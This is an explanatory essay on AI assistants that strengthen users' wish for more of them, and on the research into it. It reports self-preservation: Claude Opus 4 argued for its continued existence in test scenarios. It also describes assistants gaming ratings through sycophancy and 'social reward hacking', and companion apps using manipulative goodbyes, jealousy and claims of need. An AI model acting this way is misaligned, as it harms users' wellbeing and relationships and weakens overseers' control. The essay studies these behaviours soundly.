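# When a user wants more of the AI assistant: deferring to a preference the assistant helped create

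## What is the conflict of interest when a user wants more of the assistant?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that answer people in ordinary language and increasingly carry out work for them, such as drafting letters or writing code. People use them for advice, study, office work and company. Some users come to want more of the assistant over time. They talk to it for longer, treat it as a friend or partner, or hand over more of their work and decisions. Ordinarily, the fact that an adult wants something is a good reason to provide it, but here the company that usually gains from providing it also helped create that wish through the assistant's behaviour.

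A fostered preference is a wish that the assistant's earlier conduct helped to produce or strengthen. Deferring to it means doing what the user wants because the user wants it, even where the assistant might judge otherwise. The conflict of interest arises when an assistant's conduct strengthens a user's wish for more of that same assistant, and the assistant or the company that makes it then decides whether to honour the wish. "Decides" does not imply that the program deliberates; the next reply either gives the user what they asked for or does not, and the company's training and instructions largely determine which. A person who wants to talk for eight hours on the first day may be in trouble, but the assistant did not foster that wish.

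### Ana and Ben

Two invented users show the difficulty. Ana talks to an assistant every night. It answers at once, remembers what she told it the night before and has never been impatient with her. It sometimes suggests that she see friends, and one night she asks it to stop suggesting this. Ben, an accountant, first used an assistant to tidy his emails. It did this well and kept offering to take on more work. It now writes everything for him, and he wants it to do more.

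Ana may have a full life and find the suggestion patronising by the tenth time, or she may have let her friendships lapse since the autumn. Ben may be spending the saved hours with clients, or he may be losing the ability to notice a wrong figure. Each could word the request the same way in either case, and the assistant has little beyond the conversation to go on.

The wish for more of an assistant takes three forms, which put different things at risk:

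- More conversation, meaning longer or more frequent exchanges. The cost, if there is one, falls mainly on the user's time and attention.
- Companionship, where the user wants the assistant to be a friend, confidant or partner. This changes the assistant's role as well as the amount of use, and it bears on the user's mood and other relationships.
- More delegation, where the user wants the assistant to take over work or decisions. The risk is to skill and control. A heavy delegator may well chat less, since one instruction can set off an hour of work, so a count of minutes spent talking would miss this wish altogether.

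Ana wants both conversation and companionship. Ben wants to delegate tasks, and he might be puzzled if someone called him attached to the assistant.

### Why a taste in music is different

Assistants shape many wishes. Someone who asks for songs to work to may come to love Brazilian jazz, and few people would want the assistant to hesitate before recommending more of it. There is some commercial interest even there. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what a streaming or shopping service shows next, gain an incentive to shift people's tastes towards whatever is easier to satisfy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) discusses this problem alongside the training of assistants. But the jazz lover can take her taste to a record shop or a concert hall, and the assistant's maker earns about the same whether she prefers jazz or folk. A user who wants more of the assistant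 wants more of the maker's own product. Ben could switch to a rival product without much trouble, but Ana would find that harder because her assistant holds months of her confidences.

The assistant can also end up judging a wish that it helped create and gains from. A good baker creates a wish for more bread and profits from it, but the customer decides how much to buy and can think about it at home. Ana does much of her thinking in the conversation, so if she wonders aloud whether these nightly talks are good for her, the assistant answers. The nearest human parallel is perhaps a therapist who charges by the session and also advises the patient on whether to keep coming.

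An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be judge in their own cause, and it applies even to honest judges. Modern definitions of a conflict of interest don't depend on dishonesty either. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. A doctor can therefore have a conflict without being swayed by the money or doing anything wrong. The secondary interest is usually legitimate, as earning a living is, so long as it does not outweigh the patient's welfare. The committee looked at circumstances instead of motives for practical reasons. Outsiders can rarely establish why someone made a decision, and many decisions are close calls with plausible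 reasons on each side. Ana's and Ben's requests are both close calls of this kind.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies this idea to AI. A developer typically has a commercial interest in keeping users engaged, and it controls the training, the persona, the memory and the thresholds at which the system intervenes. Lange argues that this combination is a conflict of interest whenever what keeps users engaged differs from what is good for them, even without proof of harm. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits, which is wrong even if the venture succeeds. Because the argument is about the developer's position, it leaves open whether any particular reply to Ana served the company at her expense, and she may be better off for the nightly talks.

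### How people's ratings train an assistant

An assistant can influence users without anyone planning it, because much of its manner comes from training on ratings. A chat model begins as a program that has learned to continue text. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning from scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

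People supply some of these signals. Paid raters score or compare replies, and developers commonly train a second model to imitate the raters' choices, since nobody could read every reply. Users can also rate replies in the product with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the attractions of users' ratings for a company: they are free, they fit its commercial interest in satisfied users, and they help it tailor replies to each person. Unlike a paid rater, who usually scores a stranger's exchange, a user is rating an assistant that may be changing their own wishes.

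Suppose Ana sends a lonely message at eleven at night, and the model can either comfort her and ask what happened next, or comfort her and suggest ringing a friend. If users give the first kind of reply slightly more thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes it slightly more common for all users, even though no one at the company has decided that assistants should keep people from their friends. Ana rates one reply on one night, so her rating doesn't reflect what happens to her friendships over the winter. Williams and colleagues call this weakness of raters myopia, meaning that people may approve of a reply whose bad effects appear only later. They add that people like validation and don't see everything a chatbot does. Their worry reflects a general principle that a system trained to maximise a score has an incentive to influence whoever gives the score.

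User ratings do not always encourage flattery. As Williams and colleagues acknowledge, many people in therapy-like conversations may prefer a difficult truth to approval of something they know is bad for them, and a thumbs-down is often a reliable sign that a reply went wrong. Much depends on how heavily the developer weighs each signal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. A shorter OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that did not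 fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Ratings have a further weakness when the assistant has helped create the user's preferences. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that the usual methods treat human preferences as fixed in advance and independent of the system, whereas a continuing relationship with an assistant changes both what people want and how they perceive what they get. If Ana has grown fond of the assistant, her fondness raises the ratings she gives it, and those ratings then count as evidence that it behaves well. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. They worry about it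 most when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no adversary to look out for.

### Who has the stake

So far the assistant and the company have been discussed almost as one. They need to be considered separately because a remedy aimed at one may not affect the other.

The company has the plainest stake, because its revenue depends on people continuing to use the product. How much this affects the assistant's replies depends on what the company measures. Lange sees no conflict in training on signals that track real benefit to the user. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for benefit, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyalty when the developer knows that the scores mislead and leaves them alone because a correction would reduce engagement. The conflict proper arises with metrics tied to retention (whether people come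 back or stay subscribed) or to income. Lange thinks the problem is harder here than in finance, because an adviser's commission is distinct from the advice she gives, while in a commercial assistant the measure of engagement is closely coupled with the target of training. That claim assumes that the developer trains on engagement, which varies between companies and is difficult to check from outside. Engagement can also influence which model is released. OpenAI wrote that it tries candidate models on a small number of users before release and looks at measures that include usage patterns.

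The trained model, by contrast, has dispositions. If ratings have favoured agreeable replies, it will tend to agree with Ana whether or not her subscription makes money. Lange likewise argues that sycophancy arises wherever developers train on human ratings, whatever their business model. A charity that ran an assistant at a loss could therefore still have one that gives way too easily. "Interest" is probably the wrong word here, since the model gains nothing. A distinction from professional ethics fits better. In *Commentary On Taking a Position of Influence*, the philosopher Michael Davis separates failures of competence, where an engineer lacks the knowledge the job requires, from failures of independence, where pressures or loyalties make a competent engineer less likely to do the job as a competent colleague would. A model fails in independence if it could describe Ana's situation accurately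 but its training tilts it towards the answer she will like.

More speculatively, a model might have its own interest in being kept. In its commitments on retiring old models, Anthropic wrote that models "might have morally relevant preferences" about their replacement, and called this the most speculative of its reasons for care. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude Opus 4 model argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline and replaced, and it strongly preferred ethical means of doing so. Anthropic has since begun to hold "retirement interviews", structured conversations meant to learn a model's view of its retirement. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. None of this establishes that a model wants anything, because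 a system trained on human writing could produce pleas for survival without having a stake in the outcome. The possibility bears on Ana because Anthropic lists users' attachment to a particular model among the downsides of retiring it, so a model with an interest in being kept would have a reason to encourage her attachment.

### Two errors

An assistant can make two opposite mistakes with Ana and Ben. It can exploit a wish that it helped to create, treating "she asked for it" as a complete justification, or it can be paternalistic and override an adult's considered choice for their own good. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, addresses both. It lists flattery, manipulation and "fostering isolation" among the things people often see as corrosive, and describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It accepts the forms of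 reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and the document treats that as acceptable unless the person has said that they want to improve. By that standard, Ben can have his drafts written for him. For people who rely on Claude emotionally, the document suggests that Claude support them while showing that it cares about their having other good sources of support, which is more or less what Ana has asked her assistant to stop doing.

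The same document calls Claude "central to Anthropic's commercial success", so the company that wrote the test for acceptable reliance also gains when users pass it. This doesn't make the test a bad one, but it makes it more important what counts as reflection and whether a wish the assistant encouraged can still be the user's own. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also notes that people may disagree about what counts as social reward hacking.

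Human professionals normally handle a conflict of interest by disclosing it and letting the client choose. In his commentary, Davis discusses a university vice-president who asks an engineering professor to join a committee that awards grants while the professor is applying for one. If the conflict is mild and avoiding it would be burdensome, the employer may accept it with informed consent, and that decision belongs to the employer. This method works poorly for Ana because her consent to more of the assistant would express the same wish that is in question. The information she would need to weigh it would also probably come from the assistant.

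Trying hard to be fair does not solve the problem either. Davis observes that the professor may favour his own proposal without knowing it, or may "bend over backward to be fair" and end up too lenient towards his competitors. Even he cannot know whose interest he will serve. Likewise, a company worried about being accused of exploitation could train an assistant to lecture Ana about her friends every night and to refuse to do sensible work for Ben. The professor can leave the room when his own proposal comes up, but the assistant cannot withdraw in the same way, because once Ana has made her request, dropping the suggestions and repeating them are both answers to it.

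## Does using an assistant make people want it more?

The conflict of interest depends on the factual claim that an assistant's conduct can strengthen a user's wish for more of it. Ana's case doesn't establish this. She may have been lonely before she opened the app, and a lonely person might talk to an assistant more and want it more whatever it did. Surveys of heavy users have the same problem. To avoid it, researchers have to randomly assign who talks to what, then compare what people want afterwards. Several teams have now done this and found that contact modestly increases the wish for more in the short run. There is less evidence on whether the increase lasts, and a follow-up after a year found no reliable difference.

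### Four weeks with a warm or a cold assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial. Kirk, who also led the paper on social reward hacking, and her team tried to vary only how much the assistant behaves as if it wanted a relationship.

The researchers started from an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B. As a model works out its next word, it represents the conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that they could add to those lists to make the model warmer, so that it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and expressed interest in the bond. Subtracting the vector made the model formal and detached. They used five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's ordinary manner)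 to +1 (warmest). They chose steering over instructing the model to be warm, which would have been easier, because users can get a model to stop following an instruction. In simulated tests, requests to change style partway through a conversation moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale and the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic (personal and emotional matters, or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones,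 on scales from 0 to 100. Everyone in the main trial was assigned an assistant, so these figures show the effect of warmth, not the effect of having an assistant at all.

People found the warm versions more engaging, especially at first. The gap shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 after the twentieth. The warm versions lost about 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained about 0.19, so a little over half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two, and the warm versions gained no advantage in helpfulness over the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically collect ratings for training after a single exchange, when warmth is most appealing, so those ratings overstate how engaging people will find it a month later.

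Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want what they like, but addiction researchers separate the two because a drug user can crave a drug more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder version of that pattern. Their main measure of wanting was one weekly question on how strongly people agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations with the AI had finished. This score, which they call separation distress, was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all groups, slightly faster with the warm versions. Over the same weeks, people's sense that the AI understood them fell, most quickly with the warm versions.

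The warm versions also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking companionship from AI in future by about 6 points, adjusting for their initial answers. Emotional topics raised it by 7.5 points compared with policy debates. A single conversation had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, so the change seems to need repeated conversations. Memory made no difference to how much people liked the assistant and little difference to most measures of attachment.

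Ratings take little effort to give, so the researchers added a choice that took up participants' own time. At the end of the month they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately for the same pay. About 44% chose to say goodbye, and these people had reported far more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-conversation trial, which implies a rate there of about 28%. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so other differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap. Goodbyes also did not distinguish warm versions from cold ones overall, because many people said goodbye to the coldest version too. They are better evidence that a month of contact builds some attachment, or some politeness,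 than that warmth does.

Talking to a warm assistant for four weeks did not measurably improve wellbeing compared with talking to a cold one. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way, and the difference in social health was 0.04, also within the margin of error. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this benefit also shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy debates helped a little and the emotional talks had no effect, although this again relies on groups that were not randomly assigned.

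### How many people wanted it more while liking it less?

Because averages can hide a minority who respond badly, Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in liking and wanting the AI for each participant. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming.

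The study expressed how much the assistant's behaviour contributed as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. This is the number of people who must be exposed to a hazard for one extra person to show the effect, and it equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between people who are exposed and people who aren't. The number was 23 for warm versions of the assistant compared with cold ones, and also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy. It was 11 for a warm assistant discussing personal matters compared with a cold one debating policy.

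One in 11 means that among 1,000 users like these, about 91 more would show the pattern after a month with the warm confidant than after a month with the cold debater. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.70 for the same comparison, this implies totals of roughly 270 in 1,000 with the warm confidant and 180 with the cold debater.

The figure of 180 is a reason to be cautious about the word "dependency", because it is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of people were forming one on a cold assistant that argued about UK policy. The sorting used only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point while their enjoyment fell by a point counts the same as someone in real trouble. Each person answered the sadness question only about four times, and much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the daily conversations. The statistical method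 also pulls each person's trend towards the group average, which for sadness was rising. The comparison between the two groups still holds, because the same crude sorting applied to both. It shows that warmth and personal topics together move more people towards wanting without liking, but not how large the effect is on each person.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI company all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where people seem to have found the behaviour overdone. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale. The median 2025 model scored 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to the neutral setting.

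### Choosing between a human and an AI

Comparing a warm assistant with a cold one leaves out Ana's other option, which is to call someone. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) included that option in two experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant. Regardless of their answer, the researchers randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Participants knew which they were talking to. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and both it and the human listener had the same instruction to be supportive. Afterwards, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time.

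Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect held whether people had first asked for an AI or a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that an earlier experience makes the same choice more likely later.

The paper's counts of first choices suggest that most of the gap of nearly 25 points came from people who talked to a human and then moved away from AI. In that group, 258 of 415 people (62.2%) had wanted an AI to begin with, and 45.5% did afterwards. In the group that talked to the AI, 358 of 529 (67.7%) had wanted one to begin with, and that share rose by only two or three points. The experiments had no group that talked to nobody, so the size of any change without a conversation is unknown. Still, the figures do not support the idea that five minutes with an AI gives people who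 were indifferent to it a strong desire for it.

The same paper reports a longer study, which MIT researchers ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them by lot to personal subjects, non-personal subjects or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants marked whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could mark both an AI and a human. Overall the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended heavily on the subject of the conversations:

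| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal subjects | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Whatever they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal subjects | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a companion policy paper by four of the same five researchers, argues that people rarely set out to find comfort in an AI. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague, receives a kind reply and comes back for more. Because an AI is always available and reliably patient, while friends may be asleep or distracted, each good experience makes returning to people seem harder. The paper treats this as a consequence of ordinary use, citing a 9.5-point rise in preference for AI in the group that talked about whatever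 they liked. The research paper's abstract states more narrowly that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal.

The two papers report the same figures for the same 981 people, so they count as one piece of evidence, and their disagreement is mostly in the wording. Emotional support made up about 10% of conversations in the free-choice group, 43% in the personal group and almost none in the non-personal group. Free-choice conversations sometimes turned personal, which would reconcile the two statements, but neither paper tests whether the people who had those conversations were the ones whose preferences moved. The free-choice group's move towards AI was reliably larger than the non-personal group's, but its move away from humans was not. "Ordinary use" is too broad a description, since a month of daily non-personal conversation changed almost nothing.

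In the short experiments, people who had asked for an AI but met a human also became more willing to choose a human, after just one five-minute chat with an untrained stranger. This suggests that path dependence doesn't make each step towards AI irreversible.

### Learning or conditioning?

Using an AI assistant might make people want more of it for two different reasons. The first is learning, in which people who underrated the AI try it and correct their view, much as someone who expects to dislike olives may order them regularly after tasting good ones. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) raises the possibility that many people avoid such companions because they wrongly predict that they won't help. The second is conditioning, in which repetition builds an urge that no longer depends on how good the experience is. Ana would reach for her phone at eleven out of habit,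 even on nights when the last few talks had bored her. Learning makes a user's wish for more a better reflection of the assistant's value to her, while conditioning strengthens the wish and may make it less accurate.

The short experiments by Shi and colleagues fit the learning explanation well, since five minutes is too little time to build a habit. People's beliefs changed along with their choices. After talking to the AI, they rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human and got the AI ended up rating its support as highly as the AI's supporters had rated it beforehand. They did not enjoy the conversation more than people who had talked to a human, though they were more satisfied with it. But learning depends on surprise, and the AI exceeded their expectations while the human listeners disappointed people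 who had chosen them. Participants also found the humans much less judgemental than they had feared. The human listeners were not professionals, and they typed about 15 words per message against the AI's 57, so participants learned how an AI compares with a stranger who is typing, but little about how it compares with a friend.

The 28-day study is also consistent with learning. Daily conversations about non-personal subjects would make opening ChatGPT a habit, but they didn't change whom people chose to confide in. People learn what an AI is like as a confidant by talking to it about personal matters. Conditioning could also explain this result if only personal conversations are rewarding enough to build an urge, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

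One finding is harder to explain by learning about AI alone. Among participants who had personal conversations with the AI, the share choosing a human fell by 10 points, even though they could choose both options and had no assigned conversations with people during the month. Perhaps they felt less need for a human without thinking any worse of people. Or the AI may have made people look worse by comparison. In an experiment with 592 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that those who had just discussed a problem with a flattering AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand it. The effect was small, but it was not a response to anything the friend, partner or relative had done.

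The case for wanting without liking rests mainly on the trial by Kirk and colleagues. With the warm versions, enjoyment and the sense of being understood fell, sadness at parting rose, and wellbeing did not improve. If learning alone explained the wanting, people who came to enjoy an AI less would want it less. Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades in human friendships while attachment deepens, but they reply that understanding grows in a good friendship, whereas it declined in the trial.

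Each part of this result has a less worrying reading. The warm versions lost only about three points of engagement over the month and were still ahead of the cold ones at the end. Someone could find them a little less novel, still think better of AI company than before, and reasonably intend to use it again. Sadness at the end of a month-long routine is common, and 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting to use the AI. One item in the weekly questionnaire, on whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions, came closer. The researchers combined it with a question about acting on the AI's advice. On the combined measure, warmth added only 2.7 points, but emotional topics added 8.6, and the effect of emotional topics grew over the month.

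Learning therefore accounts for most of what these studies found, including the largest group in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the 45% whose liking and wanting rose together. Conditioning remains a possible explanation for a minority, based on one question about sadness. A better test would separately track people's opinion of the AI and their urge to use it over many months, to see whether the urge kept growing after the opinion stopped changing.

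### Whether the wish lasts

All of these researchers paid their participants and, apart from the goodbye choice, judged what people wanted from participants' own reports of their feelings or intentions. The 28-day study enrolled 2,539 people but analyzed only 981, partly because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who missed too many daily conversations. Those who remained were willing to keep up a daily habit with a chatbot.

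In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and someone to talk to than the word-game group after one week and after two, but the difference was gone by the third. The questions were about company in general, not Replika, so even the temporary rise may not have been a wish for more of the app.

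The longest follow-up involved fewer people. Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, had one group use an assigned assistant daily for five weeks for emotional purposes, such as talking through personal struggles, while another group used AI as they normally would. Attachment rose in the assigned group, but neither group reported more dependence. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, questioned 114 of the same people a year later and found no reliable difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use, or the wish to use AI for company or escape. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so it could have missed a smaller lasting effect. The comparison group was also free to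 use AI as much as it liked throughout the year.

Suh and colleagues found that people's motives for using AI were fairly stable. Those who most wanted to use it at the end of the five weeks also tended to want it most a year later (a correlation of 0.75). This suggests that much of the difference between someone like Ana and someone who never thinks of confiding in a chatbot predates any particular month of use. But the correlation only compares people with one another, so it would be the same if everyone's wish to use AI had grown by the same amount.

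## Which behaviours of an assistant keep users from leaving?

Kirk and colleagues varied an assistant's overall manner, so their trial cannot show which specific behaviours made people want more of it. Other researchers have studied narrower behaviours, such as how a chatbot replies to a goodbye, whether it takes the user's side in a quarrel, and whether it claims to need the user. Some of these studies measure how long people stay once they have decided to go, and others examine whether people would come back. The same reply can keep people longer and make them less likely to return.

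### Appeals at the goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of real conversations for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These phrases appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the most engaged ones. When a user says goodbye, the app can recognise that they are about to leave and reply before they do.

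The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged every reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic that they counted as emotional manipulation. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), produced none. A program wrote the user's half of every conversation, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The audit shows what a new user is likely to meet after a few messages, and regular users may meet such replies more or less often.

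To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion named Jessie and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random, five of which came from the audit. Participants could then click a prominent button to end the chat or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short goodbye exchange with an imaginary app and rated how strongly they intended to stop using it.

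| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Time spent after it | Messages sent after it | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Protests at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
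| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline claim of up to 14 times as much engagement refers to the number of messages sent, which averaged about a quarter of a message per person after the neutral farewell. The most effective reply kept people less than a minute and a half longer.

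Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra chatting. When the tactic was a hint of something left untold, curiosity explained it. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words for all five tactics but none of the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick protest and left. In 250 conversations where people had kept writing, about three-quarters of them repeated that they were going, and 43% answered politely. One participant, whom Jessie had "grabbed", offered to talk again after eight that evening. A further experiment with 1,160 people tested only the hint. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, left enjoyment unchanged, and worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

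These experiments stopped when the participant closed the chat, so they don't show whether anyone would have come back the next day. People's stated intentions suggest that pleas and restraint would drive users away. The hint kept people in the chat longest without raising their intention to quit, although readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tested replies for longer sessions and fewer cancellations would probably keep the hint. Its records would also show 80 more seconds of use, which could be mistaken for evidence that users wanted to stay, even though many of them had said twice that they were leaving.

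### Taking the user's side

Agreement affects users' decision to return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studies what it calls social sycophancy, meaning approval of the user's actions and self-image as well as of their factual claims. Across 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had answered yes in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In an example reported in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), someone had left rubbish in the branches of a tree because a park had no bins, and a model told them they had done their best.

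The 49% figure is based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved. On general advice questions, the median model gave 885 such replies to 3,027 questions, so most of its answers did neither clearly.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve of the user's conduct or to disapprove of it. Compared with people who met the disapproving version, those who met the approving one:

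- rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, a 25% increase
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and trusted the model 8% to 9% more
- were 13% more likely to say that they would use it again for similar questions.

Participants often described the approving model as "objective" or "honest". When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

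How much of the 13% comes from flattery depends on what the approving model was compared with. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. People may well have preferred the approving model partly because the other one was harsh and sometimes wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval.

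*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision, in which participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. The advice was measurably sycophantic but still moved them away from their initial leanings on average, though more flattery weakened this effect. The tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Cheng and colleagues. People who want to make a good decision have a reason to value information over praise, while people who have just described a quarrel with a sister may mostly want to hear that they were right. If so, agreement should appeal most to users in conversations like Ana's and less in ones like Ben's, where a flattering wrong figure would harm him.

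Agreement and warmth also seem to be separate influences. Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of the replies, and a friendly, human-like tone did not change people's judgements of the conflict or their willingness to return. Cinoo Lee, a co-author, told the Associated Press in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions." But those participants read only one reply, and Kirk and colleagues found that warmth did have an effect over weeks.

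Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the study, told KIOS that sycophancy resembles social media in creating "addictive, personalized feedback loops". The experiments measured a stated intention after one conversation, so they do not show such a loop, which would require people to return, receive more approval and then want it more.

### Claims of need and exclusivity

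A companion can also present itself as needing care. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 paper in which De Freitas argues that people become attached to companions partly because they receive comfort from them and partly because they feel they are caring for them. A user who feels responsible for the companion's feelings has a reason to come back even when they get nothing from the conversation.

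*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) contains the best descriptions of this. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman's companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, and her assurances never settled the question. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it worried that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was troubling it.

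Companions expressed exclusivity by claiming that other people would not understand. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not grasp what it meant to her and that he would stay by her side regardless. Some companions also expressed jealousy. While one woman was visiting her real boyfriend, her companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else.

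Participants also described constant follow-up questions, even when a conversation could have ended naturally. A man who had felt low told his companion he felt better. It asked him to describe the feeling, then offered to sweet-talk him for a while.

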